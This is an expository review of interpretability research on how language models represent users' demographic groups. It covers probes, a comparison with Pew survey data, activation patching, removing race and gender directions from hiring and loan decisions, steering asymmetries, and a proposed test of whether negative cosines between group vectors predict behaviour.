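There is strong evidence that a user's identity can be read from a model's activations. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses 2,500 prompts in which users state their gender, race and class. Each prompt also mentions someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour, so the classifier must distinguish the user from other people. In three open models with 14 to 24 billion parameters, a logistic probe ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other more than 98% of the time for all three attributes.

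The same probes picked up indirect cues. When users mentioned only their jobs, the models' gender projections had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. Class projections correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.40 to 0.70. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also reused the 59 items that Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans had asked people to rate. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS ordered 80% of the item pairs the same way people did on gender and race, and 68% on class. Guessing would give 50% in each case.

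These results link the activations to facts about the world along one axis at a time, so they don't show how several groups lie relative to each other. A probe can separate two groups perfectly whether they are close together or far apart, as long as they don't overlap.

### Comparing the arrangement with a survey

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compares the arrangement of group vectors with real opinions. It is a single-author preprint, so its results are provisional, but its design suits the question unusually well.

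The opinions come from surveys of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Robbani divides the respondents into 169 demographic cells, each combining two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The cells cover six pairs of attributes, such as age and party.

Robbani uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart two cells are on a question. This is the least amount of shifting along the answer scale that turns one group's answers into the other's. Suppose 50% of one group disagree with a statement, 30% are neutral and 20% agree, and the figures for another group are 30%, 30% and 40%. Matching them means moving 20% of the answers by two steps, so the distance is 0.4. Robbani averages this distance over up to 300 questions for each pair of cells.

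Robbani describes each cell to Mistral-7B in four wordings and records the final token's activation at 1,089 locations: 33 points in the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads, and 32 feed-forward blocks, which are the parts of a layer that process each token separately. The distance between two cells at a location is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Robbani then computes the rank correlation between the model's distances and the survey's, separately for each type of cell.

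With so many locations, the best one would look good by chance. When Robbani shuffled the cells, the best of the 1,024 heads had a correlation above 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type, in one shuffle out of 20. The corrected values therefore come from choosing a head on part of the data and scoring it on the rest:

| Type of cell | Best point in the residual stream | Best attention head | Attention head, corrected |
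|---|---|---|---|
| Age by party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| Education by income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| Religion by party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Race by party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Race by ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| Race by religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

Noise explains only part of the gap between these values and 1. Robbani estimates that noise in the survey and the prompts would cap the correlation at 0.84 to 0.96. One head that did well across all six types reached 74% of this cap for age by party, but only 39% for race by religion.

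Similar wording could also produce a match. Prompts for Democrats of different ages share the word "Democrat", and Democrats of different ages also tend to have similar opinions. Robbani checked this with a small text encoder. The encoder's distances alone correlated with the survey's at 0.21 to 0.64. After controlling for the encoder's distances, the same head still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 in five types. For race by religion, the correlation was 0.23 (p = 0.056).

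The pattern held in Qwen3-8B and two further-trained versions of it. In all three models, five types passed the correction for choosing the best head, and race by religion failed. The race by religion result also depended heavily on wording. In Mistral, the best head had a correlation of 0.16 with one wording and 0.45 with another. So the evidence that the geometry matches real group differences is weakest for races and religions, where readers are perhaps most likely to take a negative cosine as a statement about people.

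Even the correlation of 0.63 doesn't show that the sign of a cosine is meaningful. Rank correlations depend only on order, so cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88 would give the same correlation as cosines of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.6. The survey distances also have no sign to compare with the cosine's, because the smallest possible difference between two groups is zero.

A researcher could test the sign against a survey by processing the answers in the same way as the activations. Each group gets a list of its average answers, one per question, and the researcher subtracts the average of all the groups from each list. If pensioners and students usually fall on opposite sides of the average, the cosine between their lists will be negative. Centring forces down the average cosine in both the survey and the model, so the test is whether the same pairs fall below that average in both.

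### What centring did to the match

Robbani also subtracted the average of all 169 cells from the residual stream activations. Before the subtraction, every pair of cells at layer 17 had a cosine of at least 0.73, and every pair of the same type had at least 0.88, so negative cosines between groups appeared only afterwards.

| Cells compared | Correlation before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
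| All types pooled | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age by party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education by income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race by religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The pooled correlation rose while the correlation fell within each of the three types that Robbani checked. This can happen because the pooled figure also reflects how the distances in one type compare with those in another. For example, suppose that two types have three pairs of cells each:

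| | Survey distances | Model distances before centring | Model distances after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Second type | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 5 |

Before centring, the rank correlation is 1 within each type but −0.54 when the types are pooled, because the model's vectors are further apart for the wrong type. Centring raises the pooled correlation to 0.89 but lowers the correlation within each type to 0.5.

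Robbani attributes the real increase to this kind of effect and keeps the uncentred activations. The decreases within types are small, so they don't show that centring generally damages the arrangement. But a researcher who reported only the pooled figures could have presented the centred cosines, including all the negative ones, as the better match to human opinion.

### Whether the answers depend on the arrangement

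To find out whether the model uses group identity, Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the predicted answers came to those of the new group. They came closer by about 0.004 on average, which is less than 2% of the error of about 0.37 between the predictions and the survey. In one example, the real gap between people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 was 11 percentage points, and the swap moved the prediction by 1.7 points. In an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the swap moved the predictions a little more, by 3.9% of their error.

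Much of the total error has nothing to do with groups, so comparing the shift with it makes the shift look too small. It is fairer to compare the shift with how much the groups really differ. For age by party, predicting each cell's answers from the average of the other cells gave an error of 0.133, which is a rough measure of those differences. The swap moved the predictions for this type by 0.0165, about an eighth as much, which is still a weak response. However, Robbani read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, and identity might matter more when the model writes freely.

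Robbani then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. The patch replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads in a layer at the token that names the identity. If the model uses the information in those outputs, its answers should move towards the real answers of the group whose activations it received.

The clearest effect was for race by ideology at layer 11 (p = 0.002), although this type had one of the weakest matches with the survey. Age by party and education by income had the best matches, but neither showed an effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Patching only the head that did well in all six types never shifted the answers significantly in the right direction, and for race by religion it moved them slightly the wrong way.

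The experiment covers only six types, with 12 pairs of groups in each, so it can't estimate how faithfulness and use are related in general. A patch to one layer may also fail because other layers carry the same information, and the patching results come from Mistral alone. Still, they are counterexamples to the idea that a model must rely on an arrangement because it is accurate.

The arrangement is also too coarse to predict which groups disagree on a particular question. Robbani trained a probe on the same head to predict each group's answers, and its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own. But when the probe had to rank the groups on a single question, its average correlation with the true order was between −0.05 and 0.07, although a correlation above 0.8 was possible despite the noise. So even if the arrangement is accurate when averaged over hundreds of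 questions, a negative cosine between two groups isn't enough to conclude that they disagree about a specific issue such as taxes.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Other experiments show that models sometimes rely on demographic directions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports experiments in which models decided which applicants to interview. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. Adding a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10% produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, favouring black applicants over white applicants and women over men.

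They then computed a race direction and a gender direction for every layer from a separate, synthetic set of texts. Each one is a difference in means, with every coordinate divided by its standard deviation and the result rescaled to length one. If u is such a direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' projections onto it, the intervention replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

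Suppose the race direction u lies along the first coordinate, and the white and black averages project to 5 and 3 on it. The midpoint is 4, so an activation at (5, 2) moves to (4, 2). Every applicant's activation ends up at 4 on the race direction, and its perpendicular components stay the same.

Applying this method to all layers and tokens of four open models reduced the gaps to typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. It also worked when résumés gave no names but mentioned a college that suggested the applicant's race. The smaller gaps don't seem to come from general damage to the models, because acceptance rates in the unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by under 0.5 points in two models but by 3.7 points in the smaller Gemma-3 model.

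This is good evidence that the decisions depended on something along those directions, but not that the models represent black and white applicants as opposites. With only two groups, moving everyone to the midpoint removes the difference between the averages whether the groups are opposite ends of a scale or two separate categories.

Removing a direction can also leave bias behind. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite Gonen and Goldberg (2019) for the finding that biases in word embeddings persisted in subtler forms after debiasing. For example, suppose the first coordinate is gender, and "nurse" is at (2, 3, 0), "receptionist" at (2, 2.8, 0) and "mechanic" at (−2, 0, 3). Setting the first coordinate to zero removes the gender direction, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "mechanic". A program that learned from these neighbours could reproduce the stereotype without any gender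 coordinate. Karvonen and Marks aim to neutralise the direction's influence on decisions, not to erase every association.

### Whether a race direction transfers between tasks

Karvonen and Marks's intervention worked on résumés even though its directions came from different texts. An earlier experiment by Nguyen and Tan (2025), reported in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success. They gave two small models invented university and job applications with names that suggested the applicant's race. In Gemma 2B, they looked for a race subspace, a set of directions rather than a single one. They adjusted it so that swapping two applicants' components within the subspace matched the effect of swapping their names as closely as possible.

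The subspace had 500 of 2,048 dimensions. To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's component in this subspace with the average over all races. Their bias score measures how much decisions vary across four races for the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 (no variation) to 50. Averaging lowered the score from 13.54 to 5.75 in the admissions task.

They then applied a subspace learned from admissions to three other settings:

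| New setting | Original score | Race averaging | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95, removing a random subspace |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11, with nearly everyone rejected | 6.52, removing a random subspace |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 | 5.05, averaging the whole activation |

Only the transfer to hiring looks like a success, and intervening on a random subspace produced nearly three quarters of that improvement. The comparison isn't quite fair in either direction, because one intervention removed a component and the other averaged it. When Nguyen and Tan removed the race subspace in the hiring task, the score rose to 12.22 and the model rejected most applicants. A matched control would average within a random subspace of the same size.

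The two studies differ in many ways that could explain their different outcomes. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and intervened at every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan changed only the final token at one layer. The second result is a reason to measure the cosine between group vectors in the same kind of prompt as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If a bulleted list changes how the model represents race, a cosine measured in free text may not apply to prompts with such a list.

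### Adding and subtracting the same vector

If two groups are opposite poles for the purposes of a decision, adding and subtracting the vector between them should have mirrored effects. Let m be the score for approving a loan minus the score for denying it, and let v be the vector from one group's average to the other's. On a straight axis,

m after adding αv = m + αs, and m after subtracting αv = m − αs

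where α is the strength and s is the effect of adding v once. If adding the vector turns approvals into denials, subtracting it should turn denials into approvals.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of black or white Americans. Gemma-3 12B approved 27.13% of the applications with black names and 27.27% of those with white names, so its answers showed no sign of bias. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for white names from the average for black names and used the difference to steer the model in both directions.

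The outcome was one-sided:

| Applications and steering | Expected for opposite poles | Expected if any strong push causes denials | Result in Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names, approved, vector added | Denials | Denials | Nearly all denied at the highest strength |
| Black names, approved, vector subtracted | No change | Denials | Little effect |
| White names, denied, vector added | No change | No change | Little effect |
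| Black names, denied, vector subtracted | Approvals | No change | Little effect |

Neither simple explanation fits all four rows. In Qwen2.5 14B the asymmetry was reversed, and steering was most effective on applications with black names. So the asymmetry seems to come from how each model processes the applications, not from a stable relation between the two groups.

This result is limited evidence because the researchers counted changed decisions, and a decision changes only when m crosses zero. The model denied nearly three quarters of the applications, and many of those may have been far from the threshold. If so, even an equal and opposite effect on m would have produced few approvals. Comparing the changes in m directly would avoid this problem.

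The steering was also far stronger than the effect of any name. Adding the vector once moves the average white-name activation onto the average black-name activation, but the experiment added it 5 to 40 times, with the most dramatic results at the top of that range. Tripathy and Buckmann report that the vector is about 1% as large as a typical activation, so adding it 40 times makes a change about 40% as large as the activation itself. The model's response to a change that large may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary applications.

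The placebo vectors, built from pairs of names within the same racial group, were much shorter and changed far fewer decisions. This makes it less likely that any change of name would have the same effect, but multiplying a shorter vector by 40 also produces a smaller intervention. Rescaling the placebo vectors to the length of the between-group vectors would separate the effects of direction and length.

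Steering in opposite directions can have opposite effects when the question is about the attribute itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked models to guess whether a user's parents came from France or Nigeria. Pushing along the race direction moved the guesses from Nigeria to France, and pushing the other way reversed the shift. The two possible answers match the two ends of the vector, but the possible decisions on a mortgage may not. The symmetry test therefore has to use the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain, since passing it on a question about ancestry wouldn't show that race affects loans symmetrically.

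If the claim concerns the cosine between two vectors, the test also needs those vectors to be built separately, because a vector and its negative always have a cosine of −1. With pensioner and student vectors that are both measured from other texts, the researcher should check whether adding the pensioner vector has a similar effect to subtracting the student vector.

### Several cues at once

Many real users belong to more than one group, so it matters how the effects combine. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five models in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They compared conversations that contained cues to a user's identity, but never stated it, with matched neutral ones. An internal signal correlated with the change in the models' recommendations, at up to 0.87. When several cues appeared together, their internal signals largely combined, but the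 changes in the recommendations were not additive.

Even when the effects of two cues add in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, their effects on the probability generally don't. Suppose a model recommends a bus pass half the time, and each of two cues raises the log-odds by 2. One cue raises the probability from 50% to 88%, an increase of 38 percentage points. Both together raise the log-odds by 4 and the probability to 98%, so the second cue adds only 10 points. A researcher should therefore check whether the effects add in log-odds before concluding that the model processes the combination in a special way.

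The model may also treat a combination of groups as something new. A negative cosine between pensioners and students means that their vectors partly cancel when added, but the best advice for a retired person who has enrolled at university could include both a senior railcard and a library card, rather than falling halfway between the usual advice for each group.

Yan and colleagues also removed the signal for one cue, which often suppressed that cue's influence better than asking the model to ignore demographics. Whether the other cues kept their influence varied greatly between models and attributes. Overlap between the directions could weaken the other cues, but this effect can be small. If two vectors have a cosine of −0.4, projecting out one leaves the other with √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 92% of its length. Larger interference would have to come from elsewhere, such as later layers that respond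 to particular combinations of cues.

### Different directions with the same effect

A more basic objection to inferring behaviour from angles is that a vector's effect depends on how the later layers respond to it, and the angle between two vectors doesn't contain that information.

For a small step, this is easy to write down. Let f be any score computed from the model's output, such as the log-odds of recommending a shared flat. Let g be the gradient, a vector that lists how sensitive f is to each coordinate of the activation. Adding a small vector v changes f by approximately g·v. Two vectors have the same effect on f whenever they have the same dot product with g, however they are placed relative to each other. With g = (1, 0):

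| Two vectors | Cosine between them | Change in f from each |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.8 | 1 |

The sentiment vectors in Llama with a cosine of −0.54 and nearly the same effect may be a real case of this.

Many perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect. In a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, a computer search found about 800 mutually perpendicular vectors, nearly all of which made the model answer in programming code. A shared useful direction could explain a handful of these, but not easily 800. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so the typical cosine would be no more than 1/√800 ≈ 0.035. The vectors were also nearly three times as long as the one the search started from, and those shortened to its length stopped producing code. Long vectors may therefore trigger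 responses that no single direction describes.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that even one direction can have several functions. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task. These results contradict the common assumptions that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

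Both assumptions matter for group vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, so using it to compare groups assumes that a vector represents the same thing at every strength. Calling two groups opposites suggests that adding their vectors should cancel their effects, but Hewitt's second experiment shows that this can fail.

### How much of the linear picture survives

Hewitt's vectors came from an optimiser that searched for this strange behaviour, while a difference in means comes from ordinary texts. Hewitt anticipates an objection based on this distinction and rejects it, arguing that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to make it precise.

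The force of this objection depends partly on the steering strength. Adding a group vector once (strength one) to the average reference activation gives the group's average activation, which lies in the middle of activations the model produces. There is no similar reason to expect a realistic activation after adding the vector 40 times. Hewitt's doubt about averages still partly applies at strength one, because an average over mixed topics may not resemble any real text. But the objection is much weaker there than for the credit study's results at high strengths.

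Hewitt also grants that linear probes and additive steering work well, and that some directions may behave linearly. The experiments show that a researcher can't assume this of a particular vector without testing it. In one encouraging case, the cosines of Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline's word axes predicted side effects in the model's answers. Karvonen and Marks's interventions also carried over to new résumés, which would not have happened if the directions had meant something different in every prompt.

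Whether a negative cosine predicts behaviour depends on the gradient. Let f be the model's tendency to give answers typical of students, and let g be the gradient of f. If g points along the student vector, adding any small vector with a negative cosine to the student vector lowers f. If g only roughly matches the student vector, the same limit applies as for a change of method. A pensioner vector with a cosine of −0.4 to the student vector is certain to lower f only when the cosine between g and the student vector is above 0.92. Below that, adding the pensioner vector can raise f. This may be why the stereotype vectors that had negative cosines with the refusal direction increased refusal.

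### A test of whether the negative cosine matters

For a negative cosine to count as evidence about behaviour, adding one group's vector should lower the model's use of the other group's attributes, and lower it more than a matched control does. For pensioners and students, the test could work like this:

1. Find questions on which mentioning a student changes the model's answer, such as where to live or how to furnish a room. Use different texts from the ones that produced the vectors.
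2. Write new prompts that mention a student, so that there is something to lower. Record the log-odds of the answers typical of students.
3. Add the pensioner vector once, at the layer where the cosine was measured, and record the log-odds again.
4. Repeat this with vectors for other groups, built from the same reference and the same number of texts, and rescaled to the same length. Choose groups whose cosines with students are close to the baseline.
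5. Compare the fall caused by the pensioner vector with the falls caused by the others.

Random vectors would be too weak a control, because adding a vector for nurses or farmers may also make the model less likely to treat someone as a student, just by introducing another kind of person. Given the negative cosine between the student and pensioner vectors, adding the pensioner vector should have a larger effect than adding either of these.

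Suppose the model gives the student answer 60% of the time. The pensioner vector lowers the log-odds of that answer by 0.9, which reduces its share to 38%. The vectors for 39 control groups lower the log-odds by 0.3 on average, which would reduce the share to 53%. If none of the control vectors lowers the log-odds by at least 0.9, p is 1/40 = 0.025.

The researcher should also reverse the roles, adding the student vector to prompts about pensioners, and check that the pensioner vector doesn't lower the attributes of nurses by just as much. Subtracting the pensioner vector then helps to tell an axis from separate categories:

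| Adding the pensioner vector | Subtracting it | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers student answers more than the controls do | Raises them more than the controls do | The groups act as opposite ends of an axis for these questions |
| Lowers them more than the controls do | Has no special effect | The two identities compete, but not as two ends of one axis |
| Lowers them as much as the controls do | Has no special effect | Any other identity displaces "student", and the negative cosine adds nothing |
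| Doesn't lower them | Has no special effect | The model doesn't use this part of the geometry for these questions |

None of the intervention studies above ran this test. Tripathy and Buckmann, like Karvonen and Marks, used a single vector between two racial groups, so they had no second vector to compare it with. Robbani's cells would be a good starting point, because the survey already shows which groups differ and on which questions. Even if the test gave a clear pass for pensioners and students, it would need to be repeated with texts matched on age.
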